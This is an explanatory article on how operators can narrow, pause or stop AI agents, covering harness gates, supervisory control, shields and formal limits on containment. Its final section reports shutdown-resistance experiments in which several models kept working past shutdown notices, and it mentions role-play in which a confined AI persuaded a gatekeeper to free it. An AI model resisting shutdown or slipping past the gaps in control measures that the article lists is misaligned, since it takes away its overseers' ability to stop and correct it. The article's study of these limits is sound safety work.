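# Can operators override an AI system to restrict where and how it acts?

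## What is an operating area, and what does it mean to override one?

An AI agent is an AI model connected to software that lets it take actions, such as running code or sending email. Its operator is the person or organisation with authority to direct, restrict or stop it. Before the agent starts work, the operator decides which folders, accounts and websites it may use and how much money it may spend. An agent's operating area is the set of places, tools, accounts and actions open to it at a given time. Operators sometimes make this area too wide, and circumstances can change after it is set, so they need a way to shrink it later or stop the agent altogether. Whether they can do so depends partly on the software around the model and partly on the model itself.

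Suppose a small firm runs an office assistant, an AI agent that uses the firm's email, shared files, the web and a payment account to answer suppliers, update spreadsheets, look up prices and pay invoices. At noon one day, the operator decides that from now on the assistant may only read files. This decision has no effect until someone turns it into a restriction on the assistant. There are several ways to do that, and they can fail for different reasons.

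### The dimensions of an operating area

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. Action-space is the range of actions the agent can take, which depends on its tools and their permissions. Autonomy is the degree to which the agent can decide how to pursue its goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. An operating area is roughly an action-space with added limits on place, time and money. The noon decision reduces the office assistant's operating area but not its autonomy, since the assistant may still choose which files to read and in what order.

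An operating area includes which systems an agent can reach and what it can do to them. IMDA distinguishes agents whose tools work only in a sandbox (an isolated computer environment meant to keep a program's effects inside it) from agents that can use the organisation's internal systems or services outside it. An agent that can read a database may or may not also be able to change it. For machines that move or act on bodies, the limits are physical. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) mentions industrial robots in safety cages, infusion pumps with set dose ranges, and flight guidance systems that crews may use only at specified altitudes and speeds and in specified weather.

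Time and money belong on the list too. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the document in which the company sets out how its models should behave, calls for a "scope of autonomy" shared between user and assistant. It suggests recording the scope with fields for the allowed tools, the latest time, the maximum cost and any constraints on particular tools. For the office assistant the whole area might look like this:

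| Dimension | Morning | After noon |
|---|---|---|
| Physical space | none; it moves nothing | none |
| Network | the firm's systems and the open web | the file store |
| Tools | email, files, browser, payments | file reader |
| Accounts | mailbox, file store, payment account | file store |
| Kinds of action | read, write, send, buy | read |
| Time | office hours | office hours |
| Budget | 500 euros a day | the cost of running the model |

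ISO/IEC (2022), the AI vocabulary published by the two main international standards bodies, uses "autonomy" in a stricter sense, only for a system that can modify its intended domain of use or its goal without external intervention, control or oversight. Such a system would in effect set its own operating area. The vocabulary calls a system under outside constraint "heteronomous", and the office assistant is heteronomous only while the operator's decisions bind it.

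An operator can define an area by listing either forbidden actions or permitted ones. A permissive area includes everything the system could technically do except the forbidden actions, while a confined area includes only the permitted actions. The operator narrows a permissive area by adding to the forbidden list and a confined area by deleting from the permitted list.

The choice between a permissive and a confined area matters because nobody has a complete and permanent list of A. In a permissive area, the operator carries out the noon decision by listing prohibitions (no sending email, no payments, no browsing, no editing files), and an action the operator forgets to list, such as deleting files, stays allowed. In a confined area, the operator removes every permission except reading files, so any action the operator forgot about is prohibited. If the software supplier adds a calendar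 tool a month later, it is automatically allowed in a permissive area but not in a confined one.

The drawback of confinement is that the agent keeps needing to do things it isn't allowed to do. OpenAI warns that if the scope is so narrow that even trivial actions need confirmation, users could get used to approving everything. Even so, current guidance leans towards confinement. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, the ministry's announcement of the framework, lists control of access to "whitelisted services" among the recommended measures. The Model Spec also largely confines the agent. Anything outside the agreed scope needs fresh approval, even if it seems to be in the user's interest, and activities such as hacking, acquiring resources or starting sub-agents (agents to which the first one delegates work) need explicit authorisation.

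A permission also does little to restrict an agent if the tool it covers has many uses. IMDA singles out computer-use agents, whose main tool is a computer with a browser, because they can do whatever a person could do at the same machine. If the office assistant were a computer-use agent, removing its email permission but leaving the browser would achieve little, because it could still open webmail.

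### Narrowing, pausing, stopping and taking over

An override is an operator's act that takes precedence over what the system would otherwise do. The noon decision narrows the operating area while the assistant keeps running. The operator could instead pause the assistant, keeping its work in place so that it can resume, or stop it, which ends the run. In a takeover, a person does the work from then on, perhaps finishing the invoices by hand. IMDA describes an arrangement in which the human can at any moment take over the agent's work or pause it and ask for a change.

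Withdrawing access leaves the agent unchanged but changes which systems will respond to it. A credential is a password, key or token that gives its holder access to a system. If the firm cancels the credential for its payment account, the assistant may keep making payment requests, but the bank will reject them.

Stopping immediately is the wrong choice for some systems. The University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019), an essay by the safety engineer John McDermid, separates systems that people can switch off from systems that must keep operating until they reach a "minimum risk state". A self-driving car needs perhaps a few tens of seconds to slow down and pull over. A ship may need several days to get to port. Software agents have a milder version of the problem. If the operator halts the office assistant halfway through a batch of payments, only some suppliers will have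 been paid, and the record of which ones may be incomplete. OpenAI therefore asks its models to prepare for abrupt shutdown before they take irreversible steps, for instance by backing up the current state and documenting what they have done.

Some overrides take effect without anyone acting at the time. McDermid gives the example of stock markets, which automatically suspend trading in a share when its value leaves a set range. The Model Spec has a milder version, requiring every scope to include a shutdown timer, after which the assistant stops acting until someone confirms a new scope. If an operator forgets about the agent, the timer makes it go idle instead of carrying on.

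### Where the operator can act

A language model produces text, and separate software called the harness connects it to its tools. When the office assistant pays an invoice, the model writes a request to use the payment tool, and the harness reads the request, carries it out and returns the result to the model. An operator can therefore intervene in the world around the system, at the harness, or in the model.

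The operator can restrict the agent in the surrounding world by changing things the agent depends on. The firm can cancel the payment credential, have the mail server refuse the assistant's account, or cut the machine's connection to the web. The operator can also restrict the agent at the harness, by removing the email, browser and payment tools from the list and setting the file tool to read-only. The harness then declines any other request, however the model words it. IMDA counts such access controls among an agent's standard components, along with guardrails (checks that monitor and constrain what the agent does) and requirements for human approval. Restrictions in either place are external enforcement, meaning that hardware or software outside the model applies them without needing the model's cooperation. How much they guarantee depends on whether they cover every route to an action.

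The quickest measure inside the model is an instruction-based override, in which the operator types that from now on the assistant may only read files. It works only if the model reads the order, recognises whose it is and obeys it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that instructions can come from the company, from developers who build on its models and from users, and that a "chain of command" determines which of them apply when they conflict. Text from other sources can also contain instructions. The Model Spec gives the example of a user who pastes in an article that ends with a line asking the assistant to search the user's email and forward what it finds to a stranger. The model should check with the user before doing this. After noon the office assistant will only be reading files, and some of them may contain sentences that look like new orders. The Model Spec states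 what OpenAI wants its models to do in such cases, but it isn't evidence that they do it.

An operator can give the model a restriction as an instruction and also have the surrounding software enforce it as a rule. OpenAI recommends keeping the scope as a structured record so that the platform can validate, enforce and audit it.

The slower way to change the model is to retrain it, which takes far longer than an operator has when a restriction is needed immediately. Retraining is also less precise than editing ordinary software. In a written program, a piece of code pays invoices, and an engineer can delete it and read the rest to check that nothing else pays them. ISO/IEC distinguishes symbolic AI, which follows explicitly defined rules, from subsymbolic AI, which relies on an implicit encoding of information derived from experience or raw data and gives outputs with some probability of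 error. Today's language models are subsymbolic, so they have no line of code for paying invoices that an engineer could delete. Training adjusts an enormous number of numerical values until the model's outputs suit the examples, and the result is a learned policy, a set of tendencies to act that nobody wrote explicitly. Engineers can train the model further on examples in which it declines to pay, but this only shifts a tendency by some amount and may shift others too, and testing is the main way to find out what changed.

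The harness, by contrast, is an ordinary program that an engineer can edit in minutes and read afterwards. This is the practical reason it matters so much where a restriction is placed, even when its wording is the same everywhere.

### Controllability, control and oversight

The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), defines controllability as the property of an AI system that allows a controller to intervene in its functioning. The controller is an authorised human or another external agent, and intervenes through control points, the parts of the system's interface where someone can apply a control. A control point may be a software function, a physical switch or a component that receives signals.

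On this account, a controllable system meets two conditions: it can represent its states to the controller well enough to be controlled, and it can accept and execute instructions that move it from one state to another. The office assistant could fail either condition. If the operator cannot see that a batch of payments is half finished, the noon order may interrupt it partway through. If the order arrives but the tools stay connected, the order has had no effect. As worded, the second condition covers both a harness that drops a tool and a model that reads an order and complies, although an operator has reason to trust these to very different degrees. It also helps to treat controllability as a matter of degree, based on how far an operator can move a system from its present state toward a chosen one in the time available.

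The specification's term for failure is "out of control state", meaning an unsafe state in which the system cannot listen for or execute feasible control instructions. The causes it lists include ordinary problems such as interrupted communication and limited resources, so a system can enter this state without acting against its operators.

ISO/IEC defines transfer of control as a change in who performs control over the system, in which one party releases a set of control points and another takes them over. The handover does not itself apply any control. If the office manager goes to lunch and hands the assistant's settings page to a colleague, control has passed, but the assistant carries on as before until the colleague uses the page. The specification calls for transfers to happen within reasonable limits of time and complexity and with minimal interruption, and it treats uncertainty during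 the handover as a hazard for designers to reduce.

All of this concerns action before or during operation, for which Manheim and Homewood reserve the word "control". They use "oversight" for work that comes after the event or belongs to policy and governance. Control aims to prevent failures, while oversight detects them, repairs them or creates incentives against the next one. Blocking the payment tool at noon is control. A manager who reads the log at five o'clock and finds that the assistant paid one invoice twice is exercising oversight, and its value depends on whether the bank can still reverse the payment. The line blurs when a person watches the system live. Manheim and Homewood call the watching "active oversight" and the resulting intervention a control, and they accept that the classification depends partly on where one draws the system's boundary. They argue more firmly that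 oversight meant to prevent harm needs some means of control behind it. TS 8200 likewise calls controllability a technical prerequisite of human oversight. Manheim and Homewood complain that regulators often use the phrase "human oversight" without saying whether they require oversight or control.

Sources disagree about how often people can control a system in real time. McDermid's University of York essay argues that human control is always possible, but that people can override a system only where they have the time, knowledge and skill. It adds that the knowledge should come from a source other than the system, since otherwise people may end up simply clicking "OK". Manheim and Homewood argue that meaningful supervision is sometimes impossible, for example where a system runs too fast for anyone to step in. Much of the conflict arises because McDermid counts the decision whether to deploy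 a system at all as a form of human control, and that decision is always open beforehand. The firm in the example made that decision when it connected the assistant to its payment account, and at noon it has to work with whatever control points it kept.

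## Which restrictions hold whatever the system has learned?

Once the harness removes the payment tool, the office assistant cannot pay an invoice, whatever its training inclines it to do. The main advantage of external enforcement is that nobody has to predict the model's behaviour. But some orders arrive too late for any outside mechanism to carry out, and some rules concern things that no mechanism can reliably recognise. Engineers had worked out much of this for factories and aircraft before language models existed.

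### What a supervisor can prevent

In 1987 the control engineers Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham published supervisory control theory, a mathematical account of what one device can prevent another from doing. The system under control, called the plant, produces events one after another. A supervisor observes them and can disable some of the events that might come next, but in the original theory it cannot make an event happen. The events it can disable are called controllable, and all others are uncontrollable. *Supervisory Control for Behavior Composition* (2016) gives the example of a machine that may break. No supervisor can enforce a rule that the machine never breaks, because it cannot disable the breaking event.

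The theory includes an exact test for whether a supervisor can enforce a given rule. Let L(G) be the set of all event sequences that the plant G can produce, and K the set of sequences that the operator is willing to permit. K̄ contains the sequences in K together with all their beginnings, and Σu is the set of uncontrollable events. In the form given in *Learning-based Formal Synthesis of Cooperative Multi-agent Systems* (2017), a supervisor that holds the plant to the specification exists if and only if

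K̄Σu ∩ L(G) ⊆ K̄

The left side contains every sequence that can occur and consists of a permitted beginning followed by one uncontrollable event. The condition requires all of these sequences to be permitted too. In other words, if the rule has been kept so far, an event the supervisor can't prevent must not break it at the next step.

This condition does not depend on what the plant has learned or tends to do, because L(G) contains every sequence of events the plant can produce, however unlikely. Retraining a model changes which of these sequences it tends to produce, but the supervisor's guarantee still holds as long as L(G) was complete to begin with.

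Suppose the firm wants a rule that no mail goes to outsiders after an override. The office assistant can send a message at once or schedule it with an outside mail service that sends it later. Scheduling is controllable because the harness can refuse to schedule a message. Dispatch by the mail service is uncontrollable because the service acts by itself. The override is also uncontrollable for the supervisor, since the operator may issue it at any moment.

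Suppose the assistant schedules a message in the morning and the operator then issues an override. This doesn't yet break the rule, because no mail has left since the override. But the mail service can still send the message, which would break it. The condition therefore fails, and no supervisor can enforce the rule on this system. Disabling every tool at noon does not stop a message that is already waiting at the mail service.

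*Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages* (2013) reviews a standard procedure for repairing such a specification. The procedure deletes the states from which an uncontrollable event breaks the rule, checks whether the deletion has exposed more such states, and repeats until none remain. For the office assistant, the first pass deletes the state in which a message is waiting and the override has come. The second pass deletes the state in which a message is waiting and the override has not yet come, because the supervisor cannot prevent the override that would lead to the deleted state. Under the remaining specification, the assistant may send outside mail immediately, until the override comes, but may never schedule it. The firm therefore has to restrict scheduling from the start of the day, before anyone knows whether there will be an override.

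The procedure gives the largest enforceable part of what the operator asked for, and there is only one such part. It can be empty, in which case the operator should not start the system.

The firm could also keep the rule and change the system. If the harness holds scheduled messages in its own queue and releases each one at its scheduled time, dispatch becomes controllable and the assistant can keep its scheduling feature. A recall command would also work if the supervisor could issue it in time. *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (2024) extends the theory to supervisors that can force events as well as disable them, and a largest enforceable part always exists in that setting too.

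### Shielding a learning system

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from rewards, so it is bound to try bad actions as it learns. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) use a program called a shield, placed between the learner and its environment, to block or replace unsafe actions. They compute the shield before learning begins.

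To build a shield, designers start with a rule that something must never happen and a simplified model of the environment that lists what might follow each action. They combine these into a game in which, each round, the environment chooses what the system observes and the system chooses an action. The system loses if it ever breaks the rule. An algorithm then finds every state from which the system can avoid ever losing, whatever the environment does. At run time, the shield allows only actions that, according to the model, are certain to lead to another such state.

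Their worked example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Each second, 0 to 1 litre flows out and, when the inlet valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in. To limit wear, the valve must keep any new setting for at least three seconds. The shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because a tank at 94 litres could gain 6 litres in those three seconds if nothing flowed out, which would bring it to its limit. The shield also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because the tank could lose up to 3 litres in the three seconds that a closed valve must stay closed.

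Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places for the shield. A preemptive shield gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, while a post-posed shield receives the learner's choice and replaces it if it is unsafe. Post-posed shielding suits an operator who wants to restrict a system after training, since it works with a fixed policy and the system needs no information about the shield. The shield has to stay in place because, as Alshiekh and colleagues point out, the final policy may still include unsafe actions even if the learner was penalized each time the shield corrected it.

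An operator can then override the system by replacing its shield with a stricter one, but this works only if the system can still satisfy the new rule from its current state. If the operator lowers the tank's limit to 95 litres when it already holds 97, no shield can prevent the violation.

Shields have become easier to produce. The software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automatically generates a model of the environment from a small simulated world and computes the shield once, before training. In one demonstration, an adversary tries to catch the agent, and the software computes the shield for the worst moves the adversary could make. The model can be generated automatically only because the environment is already a computer program, and nobody can export a comparable model of a city street or of how a firm's suppliers behave.

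### A simple controller in reserve

An outside mechanism can take control of the whole machine away from the learned system instead of correcting single actions. The computer scientist Lui Sha described the best-known design of this type, the Simplex architecture, in a 2001 article. A complex controller, which may be learned, runs the machine in normal conditions. A second controller runs alongside it and is simple enough for engineers to verify, though it may do little more than keep the machine safe. A monitor tracks the machine's state and switches to the simple controller before it is too late for that controller to bring the machine to safety. Aviation engineers call the general pattern run-time assurance.

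Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain why a learned controller needs guards around it. Critical computer-controlled systems typically have to fail less than once in a billion demands. Testing alone cannot establish so low a rate, so engineers also need a near-complete understanding of how the system works, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for machine learning at present. They therefore trust the learned part as little as possible and rely on the guards. Some guards may use machine learning themselves, but these are surrounded by simpler guards, and the last line of defence is a conventionally engineered component.

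The switch and an operator's order both have to come early enough. For example, a drone might be flying at 15 metres a second towards a boundary that the operator has just drawn. If 1.5 seconds pass while the order travels and the drone's software reacts, the drone covers 15 × 1.5 = 22.5 metres before it starts to brake. Braking at 3 metres per second squared takes another 15² ÷ (2 × 3) = 37.5 metres. The drone travels 60 metres in total, so it stops without crossing the boundary only if the boundary was at least 60 metres ahead when the operator sent the order.

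If the boundary is only 40 metres ahead, the drone crosses it at about 11 metres a second and stops 20 metres beyond, even if it carries out the order perfectly. An operator who wants to draw a boundary 40 metres ahead at any time has to limit the drone's speed beforehand to about 11.6 metres a second, just as the firm had to forbid scheduled mail before there was any override. The margin also depends on the accuracy of the numbers used to calculate it. If a tailwind reduces braking to 2 metres per second squared, the stopping distance grows to almost 79 metres.

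Software can also keep doing damage while operators work to stop it. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, cites the trading program that lost Knight Capital 460 million dollars in forty-five minutes. At that average rate, each minute between noticing the fault and halting the program cost about 10 million dollars.

Drones and driverless taxis both use geofences, which are boundaries stored in software as map coordinates, but some geofences are stricter than others. For years the Chinese manufacturer DJI built drones that would not fly in certain zones, such as those around airports. In January 2025 it turned those zones in the United States into warning zones, where the pilot decides whether to fly. The geofence is therefore no longer external enforcement, though the boundary on the map may be the same. Driverless taxi companies confine their cars to a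 mapped service area and to conditions the cars have been prepared for, and a car that cannot continue normally tries to pull over. Pulling over is safe only if the car has perceived its surroundings correctly. Fox mentions an accident in which a vehicle run by Cruise, General Motors' driverless-car company, dragged a critically injured pedestrian six metres while pulling over.

### Gates around language-model agents

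For a language-model agent, the natural place for a shield is between the model's request to use a tool and the execution of that request. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) lists about a dozen recent systems that work roughly this way. One of them, AgentSpec, has its own small language for writing rules, another controls the agent's privileges, and others intercept tool calls and allow or block each one before it runs. Their developers mostly report how often violations occurred in tests. Ray asks instead which rules such a gate can enforce at all.

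His example is an email and payments assistant much like the one in the office, with three rules. It must never email personal data to a recipient who is not on an approved list. It must never transfer more than a fixed sum to any one recipient in a day. After the user revokes access, it must send nothing further. The gate can enforce the transfer cap by keeping a running total for each recipient, and the revocation rule by remembering whether the user has revoked access. For rules of this kind, Ray proves a guarantee that holds for any stream of requests, regardless of what the model has learned to ask for.

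The guarantee covers only rules that forbid something. Such a gate cannot enforce a rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation, because it cannot determine whether the confirmation will come when the payment request arrives. If the gate allows the payment, it cannot reverse it, and if it blocks the payment, it also blocks agents that would have confirmed. A system that could hold payments until the confirmation arrived could enforce the rule. This is the same remedy as keeping scheduled mail in the harness's own queue.

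The rule about personal data raises a different difficulty, because no simple test establishes whether a message contains any. The gate has to rely on a judge, often another model, that is sometimes wrong. Ray shows that the information available to the judge determines the best possible trade-off between missing violations and blocking harmless actions. A gate can always reach a low miss rate by blocking everything. Error rates measured on harmless examples also may not hold for an adversary who rewords the material, or for a running agent whose next requests depend on what the gate has just blocked. So operators can guarantee "send nothing" and "spend at most 500 euros" whatever the system has learned, but they can only estimate statistically how reliably a gate enforces "send nothing confidential".

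Rules that check one request at a time can also miss the combined effect of several. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) includes the complaint that guardrails wrap individual calls and cannot cover combinations of them. Ray's running total addresses this for money, where it is obvious what to add up, but there is no such total for a business plan disclosed gradually over forty emails.

### What the guarantee assumes

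Each of these mechanisms depends on conditions that someone has to maintain, and most of those conditions are easier to meet in a confined area than in a permissive one.

A restriction holds whatever the system has learned only if every action passes through the check. A gate on the email tool does not stop the system from using a second mail program on the same machine, or accounts and computers that the operator does not control. A confined area blocks routes that nobody thought of, but only those that run through the gate. Groups of agents need separate attention because agents that are provably safe alone can still produce unsafe behaviour together, as Franco and Gershenson (2026) show in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*.

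The model of the world also has to be right. In the game that Alshiekh and colleagues use to construct a shield, any departure of the real environment from the model counts as a win for the system. This convention is sensible because nobody can prove anything about an environment that doesn't match its description, but it means that the proof does not cover water entering the tank at 3 litres a second, which the model rules out. With a confined area, the operator needs an accurate model only of what the permitted actions can lead to, which for the office assistant after noon means what can follow from reading a file. With a permissive area, the operator needs to know what can follow from everything else as well.

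Restrictions also depend on sensors. A guard that keeps a self-driving car away from other vehicles has to detect them, and Bloomfield and Rushby concede that this is difficult without machine learning, so the guard has some of the weakness it was meant to cover. They suggest using diverse sensing methods, adding several layers of defence, and dividing the car's operating conditions into much smaller domains. Sensors are less visible in software but matter just as much. Ray's daily transfer cap needs a trusted clock, since a clock that jumps ahead a day would give the assistant another day's allowance.

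A missing reading has opposite effects under confined and permissive rules. A drone that loses its position signal has to stop flying under a confined rule, because it can no longer confirm that it is inside a permitted zone. Under a permissive rule it carries on, because it cannot confirm that it is inside a forbidden one. Stopping is the better default only where it is safe, so a drone above a crowd needs a fallback other than cutting its motors.

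### The argument that containment is impossible

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that total containment of a superintelligence, a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than any human, is impossible in principle. Their argument rests on the halting problem. In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run for ever.

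Suppose a program, Harm, could always correctly determine whether running any program R on any data D will harm humans. Now take any program T and input I, and write a new program that first runs T on I, sealed off from the world, and then performs an act that harms humans. The new program harms humans exactly when T stops on I, so running Harm on it would show whether T stops. This would work for any T and I, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that no program can do that, so Harm cannot exist.

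Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if a control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and otherwise lets it act. They assume that a superintelligence must be able to simulate any program and that it takes the state of the world as input. On these assumptions, no single algorithm can solve every case of the containment problem. They add that approximate solutions remain possible, with an error rate that may be tiny but is never zero.

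The proof is sound under its definition of harm, but its definition of containment is stricter than an override requires. Under that definition, containment requires correctly predicting a program's whole run before it starts and permitting everything harmless. A firm that removes the payment tool does not predict whether the assistant would have paid, and it accepts that some useful payments will not happen. *Intent-Driven Computing* correctly gives "This agent stays within its refund limit" as an example of a property that no analysis can decide for arbitrary programs, but a payment service can enforce that limit with a single comparison at each refund. The impossibility result still matters where a check cannot recognise the harm when the action is taken. No tool call is labelled "harm humans", and a check that had to work out the remote consequences of each email would again depend on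 prediction.

Within weeks, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge published a reply, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). It argues that undecidability concerns a procedure for arbitrary programs, whereas engineers study particular ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Engineers likewise verify particular programs, including parts of operating systems. Alfonseca and colleagues had tried to close the gap between arbitrary and particular programs by assuming that a superintelligence can run any program. CSER answers that designers could build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines, though it accepts that such a system might be too complicated to predict in practice.

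Alfonseca and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They acknowledge that formal verification works for restricted classes of programs, such as those for train scheduling, but hold that the restrictions would make a superintelligence useless for problems like epidemics and climate change. So the two sides largely agree on the mathematics and disagree about how much a useful system has to be able to do. Current practice does not support CSER's position here. Franco and Gershenson describe present-day agents as a fixed language model coupled to a general computing device. An agent that writes and runs code executes programs that no engineer selected. Designers could leave this ability out, but they often include it because it is so useful.

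Fox raises a more technical objection to the version of the impossibility argument that rests on Rice's theorem, a 1953 generalisation of Turing's result. The theorem covers properties of what a program computes, but Fox thinks containment also depends on how the program computes it, for instance whether it writes a secret into memory that somebody else can read. On his definition, the theorem therefore leaves open whether containment is decidable. He still expects it to be undecidable, partly because of role-playing experiments in which a person acting as a confined AI talked a human gatekeeper into letting it out. Those experiments are a reason to worry about gatekeepers, but they have little bearing on computability.

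### What a bounded system has to refuse

If designers follow CSER's advice and build systems within fixed bounds, questions about the systems' behaviour become decidable again. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) gives the simplest case, in which every program an AI produces is sure to stop within a number of steps that can be calculated from the program's text. A checker can then run the program to find out whether it performs a forbidden action. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to neural networks. A single pass through an ordinary network always finishes, and an input of L bits has 2^L possible values, so in principle every input could be tested. In practice, a 100-character message takes up about 800 bits, which gives roughly 10^240 possible inputs, far too many to test.

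Melo and colleagues therefore prefer to filter the output. A judge function checks each answer, and the system replaces any answer it rejects with a dummy answer approved in advance. The combined system never gives an answer the judge would reject, however the network was trained. This guarantee is lost once someone runs the network in a loop as an agent, because the judge checks only single answers and the loop may never end. A counter that forces the whole system to halt after a fixed number of steps restores decidability. However, the counter also ends long tasks that were going well, and a dummy answer may replace a useful one.

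Even when a program's running time is limited, checking that it is safe can take a long time. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proves that a checker that is always right must, for some programs, spend almost the entire time limit on the check. Checking that a script will behave safely for an hour can therefore take about an hour. Using a different argument, Franco and Gershenson show that when memory and running time are bounded, the safety question is decidable but PSPACE-complete, which means that nobody knows an efficient general method for answering it.

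Pérez-Acle finds an asymmetry between catching violations and confirming safety when there is no time limit, which bears directly on the choice between permissive and confined areas. For example, a gatekeeper might decide whether to run programs that an AI assistant has written, under the rule that none may ever perform a certain forbidden operation. The gatekeeper can eventually catch every violation by watching the programs run, but cannot clear every safe program. One program in the paper searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden operation only if it finds one. Tests of up to a million steps find no violation, but the program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have not settled.

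A checker that allows every program not yet proved harmful will therefore admit some harmful ones, and a checker that allows only programs proved safe will reject some safe ones. Lengthening the list of safe programs does not solve the second problem. Pérez-Acle shows that any reliable list whose description takes n bits omits a safe program of about n bits. The problem rarely arose in simulations with 2.2 million random programs, and he concludes that it comes from programs built to defeat the checker. This is reassuring about ordinary scripts, but less so about a capable model that has some reason to get a program past the checker, since such a model does not write programs at random.

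According to Pérez-Acle, the gatekeeper can have a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse, but the list may include or omit any program in between. An operator who wants such a list for the office assistant has to decide what the assistant needs to do. If it only needs to read files and run a few scripts that an engineer has checked, the list is short and the gate can apply it to any model. The gate will then refuse to run any new script, even a harmless one the assistant writes to sort the supplier spreadsheet, until someone has checked it.

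## How reliably do trained AI systems obey an order to stop or to do less?

An operator with no such gate, or with one that does not cover the action, can still type an order. The firm might tell the office assistant to stop, or to do nothing but read files, and rely on the model to obey. Since 2025, several groups of researchers have measured how often models obey such orders. In most tests, most models stop when the order is clear, but the rate varies with the model, the wording of the order and the work it interrupts. A good result in one setting is therefore weak evidence about another.

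### A shutdown notice in the middle of a maths task

Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research published the best-known experiment in 2025, in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*. A system shows shutdown resistance when it prevents, delays or ignores its own shutdown. The researchers gave thirteen models a series of maths problems, each of which the model had to fetch by running a command. Partway through, the model received a notice that its next request would start a script to shut it down. A model that accepted shutdown would make the request and leave the remaining problems unsolved. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it answered later problems anyway.

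*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), a philosophical review of the arguments about shutdown, summarises how often models resisted being shut down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs when their instructions did not cover shutdown. An explicit instruction to comply with a shutdown request lowered the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. An operator who tested this instruction only on GPT-5 would have concluded that it was enough. Adding that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task lowered Grok 4's rate to 67%, and the rate fell to 2% only when the instruction gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

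Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind, proposed in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* that most of this behaviour comes from unclear instructions. They rebuilt the task for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and used a stricter measure than Palisade, which counted only successful sabotage. They counted any response other than an immediate request for the next problem as non-compliance, including attempts to submit the answers early or save the results.

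By this measure, Gemini complied in 7% of 1,000 runs when its instructions did not mention shutdown. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda told it that a shutdown notice might come and that it must comply, it complied in 84%. They then told it that allowing the shutdown took precedence over all other instructions and that it should keep requesting problems after the notice, and compliance rose to 100%.

The model's written reasoning helps explain the change. Before the clarification, Gemini had two instructions from the same user, to solve the problems and to accept a shutdown, with no indication of which took priority. In the runs where it failed despite the warning, its reasoning always mentioned a need to finish the task or at least keep its progress. Gemini also considered that the notice might be part of the puzzle in 33% of the failures without a warning and in 89% of the smaller number with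 one.

Two further tests support the same conclusion. When the shutdown order came only after the model had submitted its answers, Gemini, o3 and o4-mini (a smaller OpenAI model) complied every time, even under the original, unclarified instructions. All three also complied in every run when the clarified instructions added that the model would be wiped and replaced by a newer one, which should have provoked any drive to survive. In this task, at least, the unfinished work explains the resistance better than self-preservation does. Palisade's team seems to hold a similar view, since it titled the 2026 journal version *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*.

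People disagree more about how reassuring this is. Rajamanoharan and Nanda do not claim that their wording would work elsewhere. They found that Palisade's clarified prompts, also meant to be unambiguous, worked less well than theirs in the same environment. Even a perfect score over 1,000 runs is statistically compatible with a true failure rate of about 0.3%. One commenter on the post predicted that a general statement about obeying the user's intent would not have removed the behaviour, and that the prompt had to mention shutdown explicitly. A reply agreed, arguing that the model cannot tell what the user intends in such an odd situation. If that is right, operators have to foresee the conflict between order and task to write an instruction that resolves it.

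Thorstad doubts that these experiments show it will be hard to shut down systems whose actions would lead to human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Nothing in the maths task could cause significant harm, and it is one task in one study. Once the instructions asked for compliance, the problem lay largely with Grok 4, one of thirteen models. Rajamanoharan and Nanda had also shown that further clarification removed the behaviour in the models they tried. These are good reasons not to extrapolate from the maths task to a catastrophe. They matter less to a firm that wants to know whether its assistant will stop paying invoices at noon, because even a rare failure in an ordinary task is relevant to that question. The experiments are still limited evidence for the firm, because its assistant's usual work is not solving maths problems.

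### Stop orders in ordinary work

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test stop orders in almost any kind of work without inventing new tasks. The researchers take the record of an agent's session, cut it off at a chosen point, insert a shutdown request and ask a model for the next response. To the model, it looks as though it has been doing the task and somebody has just told it to stop.

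They drew 50 tasks or sessions from each of three sources. SWE-bench Verified consists of real faults in public software projects, Terminal-Bench 2 of difficult jobs that an agent carries out by typing commands, and SWE-chat of recorded conversations between software developers and coding agents. Each request took one of six forms:

- a plain order to stop
- an emergency halt from a human overseer
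- a production failure that needed the computing resources
- a scheduled shutdown
- the cancellation of the task
- a warning that the agent had used 95% of its budget of tokens, the units in which providers meter text

With ten points of interruption for every task and request, and seven models, this came to 63,000 tests.

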